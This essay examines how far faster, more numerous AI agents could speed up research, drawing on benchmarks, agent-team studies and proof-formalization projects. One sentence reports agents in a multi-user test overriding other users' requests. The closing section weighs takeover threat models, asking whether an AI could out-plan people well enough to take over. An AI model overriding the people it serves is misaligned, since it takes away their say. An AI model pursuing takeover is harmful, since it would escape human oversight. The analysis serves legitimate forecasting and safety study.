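Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on an ordinary desktop processor on April 15, 2019, about 15 years early. Rivest gives the running time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives it as three and a half years. A team using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task, finished on May 10 after only two months of computing.

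Neither Fabrot nor the second team found a way to skip any squarings. By Rivest's figures, Fabrot's computer did nearly 800,000 squarings a second and the second team's chip did about 15 million. A roughly twentyfold increase in serial speed cut the time to about a twentieth, so the return was proportional.

Rivest had expected processors to reach 10 billion cycles a second by 2012. They never did, mainly because they would get too hot, but other improvements to processors and arithmetic more than made up for it. The FPGA designs also used a lot of parallel computation. Squaring a 617-digit number involves many small multiplications, which a chip can do at the same time. Parallel hardware could therefore shorten each step, but it could not reduce the number of steps.

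A mathematical breakthrough that let someone find the two primes would have saved much more time, by cutting the number of squarings from 80 trillion to about two thousand. Rivest has since set a new puzzle, which should take at least 15 years according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. His estimate for the first puzzle was off by about 15 years, even though he had designed it to take a predictable time. Estimates of how long ordinary research must take deserve even less confidence.

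### The dog that thinks faster

A squaring machine only has to follow instructions, but most problems also require finding the right steps, and a thinker that can't find them gains nothing from speed. Walsh makes this objection by adapting an image from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, writing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He cites Pinker's remark about pixie dust in support, and adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

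The objection is correct about dogs. A dog has no way to work out the rules of chess, so a century of thinking wouldn't help it. Similarly, a transformer that has to answer in a single pass would give the same answer if it ran ten times as fast, only sooner.

But a person who knows the rules of chess can use extra time to find better moves, by looking further ahead or checking for mistakes. Given longer, the same person can study old games and learn to judge positions that used to confuse them. Chess programs also play better with more time, and reasoning models usually answer better, though longer reasoning sometimes makes them worse. Speed can therefore substitute for quality once a thinker can make progress, notice it and build on it, but more time doesn't help a system that is stuck.

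Walsh's point about experience is harder to answer. A fast mind could read every published chess game in an afternoon and play millions more against itself. But it could not get a surgeon's experience that way, because patients would still take just as long to recover.

### When thinking is only part of the job

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and for 30 of them the researchers can only wait for cells to grow or equipment to arrive. If they think 50 times as fast, the other 70 weeks shrink to 1.4. The project now takes 31.4 weeks, so it is only 3.2 times as fast. Thinking 500 times as fast would save just over one more week. This is Amdahl's law, with waiting as the part that can't be sped up. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for different amounts of waiting.

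| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 50 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For a project that is mostly waiting, even a tenfold increase in thinking speed achieves almost everything that speed can achieve.

The table treats the waiting as fixed, but part of it usually comes from failed tests. Suppose one idea in 50 works and each test takes three weeks. A researcher who picks ideas at random needs 50 tests on average, or 150 weeks. One with good judgment, whose chosen ideas work one time in five, needs five tests on average, or 15 weeks. One with perfect judgment needs a single test, or three weeks. Better judgment could therefore make the search here up to 50 times as fast without shortening any test. Beyond that, only a shorter test would speed it up.

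Faster thinking gives a researcher more time between tests to study earlier results and discard bad ideas. *You can't skip exploration* divides the output of research into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. More laboratories increase the first factor. The other two depend on the researcher, so extra thought could improve them and reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

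### Measuring the value of good experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this saving in AI research, where experiments run on computers. They wrote eight research tasks and kept them secret so the tested models could not have seen them before. A sample task in the same style, which they left out of the test, is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

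The system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill has little effect on the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one chip and must end within 120 hours of starting. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

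The result is a compute multiplier. If the best human needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), roughly equivalent to finishing 40 hours of expert-led experiments in 17. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

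Final scores rose much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored how much computing each attempt used, performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear recent speed-up. Both trends can be true because, when extra computing improves a score only slowly, a slightly better score can be equivalent to a large increase in computing. A laboratory short of chips would care about the faster trend, while one that wanted the best possible result might care more about the slower one.

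The runs also offer some evidence on the fast-thinking dog, because more capable models made better use of additional time. Older models such as o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

Jaffe and Sherburn then tested whether more thought could replace experiments. They ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort, and its multiplier rose with the number of tokens it wrote. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and list conditions for stopping a test early. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently as the same model at its usual maximum effort,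 but cost 53% more to run. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

Accurate predictions would save the most, since a researcher can skip an experiment whose result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, and compared their errors with those of a simple guess that the next score would equal the last one. Because training runs vary randomly, no predictor can get its error below a certain minimum. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the simple guess's error and this minimum. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

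The best human experts still judged evidence better in one respect, because they first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions had one either, so 40 hours of computing may be too little to expect one.

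These tasks are easier than most research because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. On versions of four tasks without that score, two models' multipliers fell to about half or less of their usual values, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also come with the problem already chosen, so they don't test the skill that *TastyBench* (2025) describes as picking which mountain to climb, as opposed to how to climb it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgment by asking models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

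TasteVal is therefore good evidence that judgment can reduce the number of experiments needed in well-defined work with fast feedback. The same multiplier would save far more time in biology, where one test can take weeks, but nobody has measured whether models would achieve it there.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers a general way to think about such limits. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labor or land adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon.

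He lists five factors that could hold back a very intelligent system. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments must be done in sequence. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have many theories, he argues, and even a superintelligence might not be able to choose among them without results from a larger accelerator. The third is complexity, including chaotic systems that no one can predict far ahead. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws and people's habits, and the fifth is the laws of physics.

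Most of these limits can loosen with time. An intelligent system could invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build the accelerator. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less later, although physical laws will always limit it.

He applies this reasoning to biology. By his count, the field gets about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks they could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

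Amodei gives several reasons to think that intelligence limits the number of these discoveries. The same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This is reasonable evidence that clever people miss opportunities, but weaker evidence for the figure of ten. The discoveries that look obvious in hindsight are the ones that worked, and nobody keeps a similar list of ideas that looked just as promising and failed.

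Others think Amodei gives the limits too much weight. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair objection to the claim that the limits are permanent, but Amodei also expects AI to get around many of them, so the two disagree mainly about how long that will take.

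### Running tests at once or on a computer

Running many tests at the same time can shorten the wait. The researcher who picks ideas at random has a one in 50 chance of success each time. Ten laboratories testing ten such ideas at once would find one that works in about 16 weeks on average, nearly as soon as a single laboratory with good judgment. Parallel experiments can therefore make up for poor judgment, but here they would take about 55 tests instead of five.

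Extra laboratories help much less when each test depends on the result of the last. Suppose a new treatment has ten parts, each with ten possible versions, and researchers can test a part only after they have settled the earlier ones. Each test takes three weeks. Ten laboratories can test all ten versions of a part at once, so the project takes 30 weeks. To finish in three weeks, researchers would have to test all ten billion combinations at once. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that a longer computing run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

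Amodei argues that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so large numbers of researchers could pursue them at the same time. He still expects an unavoidable delay, because experiments take time and people rarely get everything right on the first attempt. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one. The second might need no more progress per year than the first, but it leaves far less time for repeated rounds of experiments.

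Simulation can also shorten the wait, because a computer can sometimes run a process much faster than nature does. But systems such as GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 reduce the need for new experiments by relying on decades of old observations. And if an accurate simulation has to follow many steps that each depend on the last, as with colliding particles, more processors may not make it much faster.

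Some of the waiting in medicine is avoidable. Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work, and a trial has to separate the drug's effect from ordinary differences between patients. If the effect is ten times as large, the trial needs only about a hundredth as many patients. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten the trials without any change in the law. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two.

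But a smaller trial does not make a disease progress faster. Amodei expects better laboratory models and simulations to matter most for anti-aging drugs, whose effects could take decades to appear. A simulation that matched everything known about human aging might still be wrong about a new drug, and the most direct way to check would take as long as the trial the simulation was meant to replace.

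## What more copies buy

A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find, hire and train them, while an AI developer with enough chips can start a thousand copies of one good AI engineer in an afternoon. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains. The gains depend mostly on whether the copies all attempt the same problem, divide one large job among themselves, or do unrelated jobs.

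### Many attempts at one problem

If *n* independent attempts at a problem each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

As long as success remains unlikely, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of success almost tenfold, so the return is nearly proportional. The return diminishes once success becomes likely, because a second correct answer adds nothing to the first. Extra copies are therefore most useful here on hard problems that each copy still has some chance of solving.

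Attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent, since a task that one copy fails may be one that they all fail. GPT-5, for example, failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it could never do those tasks, more attempts would not raise its success rate on the whole group above about two thirds.

Extra attempts also help little without a reliable way to recognize the right answer. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. A million copies would produce more of both in the same ratio, so a user who picked an accepted answer at random would still be wrong five times out of six.

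Copies can do better by sharing what they find. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory for notes and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team solved as many tasks as four times that number of agents working alone, and the advantage grew with team size. The teams still solved only 8% of the tasks, compared with 4.6% for separate attempts. On a task that asked for the smallest program able to read handwritten digits accurately, four communicating agents got down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human entry. Park and colleagues also report that separate attempts may do better when computing is scarce or when agents have no clear measure of progress.

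### Dividing one job

Gustafson replied to Amdahl's law that people with more processors take on larger jobs. Under his own law, from 1988, if a fraction *s* of the working time goes to the part of the job that cannot be split among processors, *N* processors can do *s* + (1 − *s*)*N* times as much work as one in the same time.

Suppose a polling firm needs one day to plan a survey and one interviewer needs four days to carry it out. With a hundred interviewers, the firm finishes the survey only 4.8 times as fast, because the day of planning remains. If it instead keeps to the five-day schedule, it can do a hundred times as many interviews, which is about 80 times as much total work by Gustafson's formula. But the margin of error shrinks only tenfold, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interviews.

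Neither formula includes the effort of coordinating people's work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, made this problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from the people who were doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Every pair is a possible line of communication, so ten people have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Brooks recommended organizing programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and specialists support them.

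*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the time a team needs as the work divided by the number of people, plus coordination time that grows with the number of people. In one of its examples, read here as days, the work would take one person 5,000 days and each team member adds half a day to the schedule. Fifty people finish in 125 days, and two hundred also need 125. The fastest team has a hundred people and finishes in 100 days, about 50 times as fast as one person would. Liang chose the coordination times for illustration, so only the shape of the curve matters. Speed rises with team size, peaks and then falls, a pattern that none of the curves considered so far showed.

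Workers also duplicate one another's efforts. Two programmers may fix the same bug, or two laboratories may race for the same discovery, and the slower one then adds little. Assigning tasks in advance prevents some of this, but only when someone already knows what the tasks are.

### Many unrelated jobs

A thousand copies that each answer a different customer's question or translate a different book don't need to communicate, so their combined output is close to a thousand times that of one copy, as long as each has its own share of computing. The claim of proportional advantage comes closest to being true for tasks like these, which include much of what companies now pay people to do.

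The value of the output may still grow more slowly. A publisher would translate its most promising books first, so the thousandth translation would probably earn less than the tenth. The jobs may also need something that more copies don't supply, such as laboratory space or a manager's approval.

Searching software for security flaws is close to this kind of work, because agents can search different files separately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the research, reports that they found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used about a third as many tokens per flaw overall, but about half of its flaws were outside the core directories that the separate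 agents had been told to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so communication mainly let the agents choose new places to look.

### The parallelization exponent

Forecasters often summarize all of these effects with one number, the parallelization exponent λ, where *n* workers produce *n*^λ times as much as one. If λ is 1, output is proportional to the number of workers, and if λ is 0, extra workers add nothing.

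| Workers | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 32 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 16 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 251 | 63 |

The choice of exponent matters a great deal when there are many copies. A million copies count as more than 30,000 workers at an exponent of 0.75 but as 63 at 0.3. The exponent also affects how a developer should use its chips. Suppose the same hardware can run either 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times human speed. If output is proportional to speed, the faster group produces 1.8 times as much as the larger one at an exponent of 0.75, and four times as much at 0.4.

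*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will add so much research effort that the world could make a century of technological progress in a decade. The paper discounts added effort with an exponent of 3/4, so a hundredfold increase counts as 32-fold. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. With an exponent of 0.3, the same increase would count as only fourfold.

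The idea comes from economic models of growth, in which researchers "step on each other's toes" by pursuing the same discoveries. The values used for the exponent are closer to assumptions than measurements. The exponent is hard to isolate from historical data, because output per researcher would also fall if ideas became harder to find as a field matured. Even a good estimate for human scientists might not apply to copies of an AI, which communicate differently and have more in common with one another. A single exponent also can't describe both a thousand unrelated translations, where it would be near 1, and a project that slows down when people join it.

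### Agent teams in controlled tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of AI teams with single agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents never communicated and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The table gives a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

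| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. Teams did well on finance tasks because the work split naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from materials, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Discussing these unnecessary tasks used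 up computing that the agents needed for planning.

Performance didn't keep rising as teams grew. In a test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the gains for one kind of team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank beyond five. Teams helped least where one agent already did well, which was the finding that held up best in Kim and colleagues' statistical checks. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse.

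These results are weaker evidence about the value of extra hardware than they seem. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same overall computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had less of it. That is a fair test of how to use a fixed budget, but a developer with a thousand times the chips could give every copy a full budget. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the software-repair and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, too few to treat a change of 2% as meaningful.

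In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested a wider range of team sizes. They had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalog. Each agent used the fewest tokens, on average, in teams of about eight, which they call the efficient size. But the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, and someone paying for one finished application would care about the total. They didn't test whether the larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

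Teams have further trouble when their members serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Larger teams sometimes stalled, and some agents overrode other users' requests. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped.

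### Proofs by dozens of agents, then a thousand

Agent teams have had their largest successes in formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean code.

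The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working well together. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a difficult statement into easier ones, and others could look up which of these were ready to work on. The model had already shown that it could prove individual theorems, so the early attempts lacked organization.

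Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a bigger project, the formalization in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries, and about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof in roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which started from a plan that divided the proof into parts and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the finished version contains 100 milestones and about two million separate definitions and results.

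Formalization suits parallel work for several reasons. Mathematicians have already found the proof, so a team can divide it up before starting. One agent needs only the exact statement of a theorem from another, and can use it before anyone has proved it. Lean also rejects faulty proofs, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the others and nobody has to judge whose work to trust. Few jobs in business or government have any of these properties.

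Even here, many steps depend on earlier ones. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, an earlier project in which a team mostly from Tsinghua University formalized four theorems needed for the same classification. The proof of the last theorem contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and agents had to finish each level before starting the next, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most 66 times as fast as one. In practice, working in parallel made the project 4.2 times as fast.

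In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with far more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. A thousand agents form almost half a million pairs, but these agents coordinated mainly by claiming tasks and leaving notes in a shared database, which avoided most of the communication that Brooks worried about.

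The second run was 9.2 times as fast as the first, but it also used a newer model and started with 47 results that the first had already proved. It needed only a third as many tokens, so the larger team wrote about three times as many tokens per hour, and the rest of the speed-up came from needing fewer of them. If "dozens" means between 24 and 96 agents, and the extra agents account for the whole speed-up, the exponent is between 0.6 and 0.95. If they account only for the threefold increase in tokens per hour, it is between 0.3 and 0.5. The best-documented case of a thousand agents at work is therefore compatible with almost the whole range that forecasters use.

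### Is new insight serial?

Anthropic's agents rewrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles had found in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Discovery might be harder to divide among agents than rewriting a known proof, and Liang argues that it is.

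Liang models a task as a long list of decisions. An AI can make the routine ones, but a person has to make the novel ones, check the results and correct errors. If a fixed share of the decisions is novel, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. Better AI reduces that share, but human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang then applies the idea to science. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the last, so extra agents can't make the series of insights come any sooner, although a faster thinker could. If 10% of scientific work consists of such insights, AI can speed up science at most tenfold, which Liang notes is consistent with Amodei's forecast for biology.

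The model doesn't support the conclusion about insight. In the model, a decision is "novel" when the AI can't predict what the person wants. A designer's choice of color for a website could be novel in this sense, while a scientific breakthrough might not be. The model also assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, so several people could make them at the same time. Liang's formula for teams divides the decisions among the members. The claim that discoveries form a chain and the figure of 10% are separate assumptions.

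Some discoveries have to wait for others, like the steps of an inherently serial computation, but science has many lines of research, and researchers can work on different ones at once. Binder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. Even within one line of research, many agents can search for the next discovery, and the first to find it can tell the rest. Park and colleagues found a task that no single agent could solve but that a team of communicating agents solved reliably.

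Large teams of agents have had mixed results on individual famous problems. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations for moving fluids, and had an answer 88 hours later. People still dispute how much the agents' starting point owed to Tristan Buckmaster and other mathematicians. The result shows that a large team can make a discovery, but nobody has published what a hundred agents would have achieved in the same time, so we don't know how much the team's size mattered. In another project, 117 agents working on P versus NP had proved 457 intermediate results after about twenty hours. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, sees no sign that these brought an answer any closer, so the number of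 proven results can grow in proportion to the number of agents without bringing them closer to a solution.

Liang wrote in March 2026 that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" but very effective at exploiting existing knowledge. That prediction failed in mathematics within months, though Liang had allowed for this in fields where a computer can check the answers. The prediction is still largely untested in other fields.

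### Do identical copies work better together?

Copies of one AI have some advantages over a team of people. A copy can start with everything its original had in its context window, so it doesn't need the training that new people need when they join one of Brooks's late projects, which slows the work down. Copies also use words in the same way. A developer can give them all the same goal, and they don't compete for promotion unless someone sets them up to.

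Running on the same model hasn't so far been enough to make agents coordinate well. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's theorem, agents that shared a model still lost track of one another's work. Anthropic's research on agent groups found that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting colleagues with no clear hierarchy. In one experiment that 冷眸 describes, each agent had only part of the information needed for a decision. Most groups combined it poorly, and even the most accurate group chose the best option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information.

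Copies also tend to make the same choices, which weakens any method that relies on a second opinion. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, averaging *n* advisers' estimates of the same quantity is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. A thousand advisers are therefore equivalent to about ten independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to about two if it is 0.5. Copies trained on the same data could easily have correlations this high on some questions, and a near-unanimous vote among them would then be weak evidence that they were right.

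Using different models is an obvious remedy, but weaker models can lower a team's performance. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, and those that debated as equals scored only 2 points higher. Having agents check one another's work seemed to help more. Teams with a coordinator contradicted themselves less often than single agents did, while teams whose agents never communicated showed no such improvement.

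A check that doesn't share the copies' assumptions is better still. Lean would reject a false proof even if a thousand copies accepted it. It doesn't check whether they have proved the theorem people had in mind, so Anthropic also used a program to compare the copies' statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of proofs in Lean. Human experts also share blind spots. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's team had to resolve 34 notable departures from a published record that mathematicians had relied on for decades.

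## Forecasting, strategy and persuasion

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps much less with forecasting, strategy and persuasion than with engineering. An AI that set out to take over the world by planning would need all three skills, and it would often learn only afterward whether it had judged correctly. No program can check a ten-year plan in advance the way the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a proof.

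### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, sort goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing software is a short-term goal, because other people can evaluate the finished work on its own merits. Raising a company's value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. Both depend on what many people do over many years, and nobody can confidently assess a strategy for either until someone has carried it out.

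They argue that a sophisticated model can beat a rule of thumb by a wide margin over short periods, but that its lead shrinks further ahead as events become less certain. Beyond some horizon, the best model does no better than the rule of thumb. A strategist who can't foresee the distant results of different plans can't use extra intelligence to choose between them. They therefore expect an AI to have a large advantage as an engineer and a much smaller one, if any, as a chief executive.

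Barak and Edelman then argue that the AI's rivals would be people with AI tools of their own. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If both have equally good engineers, the second firm has to win through better strategy, where they think intelligence counts for least. They conclude that even a malicious AI with long-term goals would not have an overwhelming advantage over people using AI with short-term goals.

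This is a better comparison than one between an AI and people without tools, but it may not favor people for long. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. The human chief executive could also stop adding anything if the AI adviser's judgment became reliably better. The executive could then overrule the adviser and lose, or follow its advice and leave the strategy to the AI.

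They also expected long-term planning to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system that gets its reward only at the end of a task learns little from attempts that reach a dead end. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end of the task, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. It has since become a standard part of training reasoning models, but even METR's longest time horizons are far from a years-long strategy that nobody can grade along the way.

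### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A system is chaotic if small errors in describing its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they are a thousand times as large as at the start. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. If the starting data were a thousand times as accurate, the errors would need another ten doublings to reach the same size, which would add only 20 days to the forecast's range. Data a million times as accurate would add 40 days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these returns logarithmic.

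The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that improvements in data extend forecasts of the real atmosphere by less and less, whereas this calculation suggests that a forecaster could always gain another 20 days. Errors about a large storm system take days to double, but errors about a single thundercloud grow much faster, and errors about a gust of wind faster still. Once forecasters have measured the large features well, each further improvement concerns smaller features and adds less time. If one improvement adds five days, the next two and a half, and so on by halves, the total gain never exceeds ten days.

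Heninger and Johnson add that some uncertainty would remain even with perfect instruments, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know an atom's position and motion. They report that after about ten days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. Other estimates of this limit are closer to two weeks.

Pinball is a simpler example of the effect. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times as accurately extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

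Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also shift unpredictably.

Nobody has calculated a horizon like this for a war or a company. Barak and Edelman say that such systems become unpredictable in a way similar to chaotic ones, not that they meet the formal definition of chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that this could make an AI's advantage smaller than expected, but says the argument does not show that the advantage would be close to zero. People are bad at predicting many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Where a rule of thumb is the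 best anyone can do, finding the right one and knowing when to apply it may still take a lot of intelligence.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos could prove too much, since people also live in a chaotic world and still make plans that work. To show that an AI could not plan much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities useful for planning. This is hard to believe while science keeps progressing, although it may be closer to the truth in politics than in chemistry.

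### Steering instead of predicting

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A planner who can keep correcting course may not need to predict far ahead.

Suppose a car's distance from its intended path doubles every minute. If it starts one centimeter off and nobody steers, it will be more than 10,000 kilometers off after half an hour. But if a driver checks its position every minute and steers back to within a centimeter of the path, it will never be more than two centimeters off. The driver only has to predict the next minute, however long the journey is.

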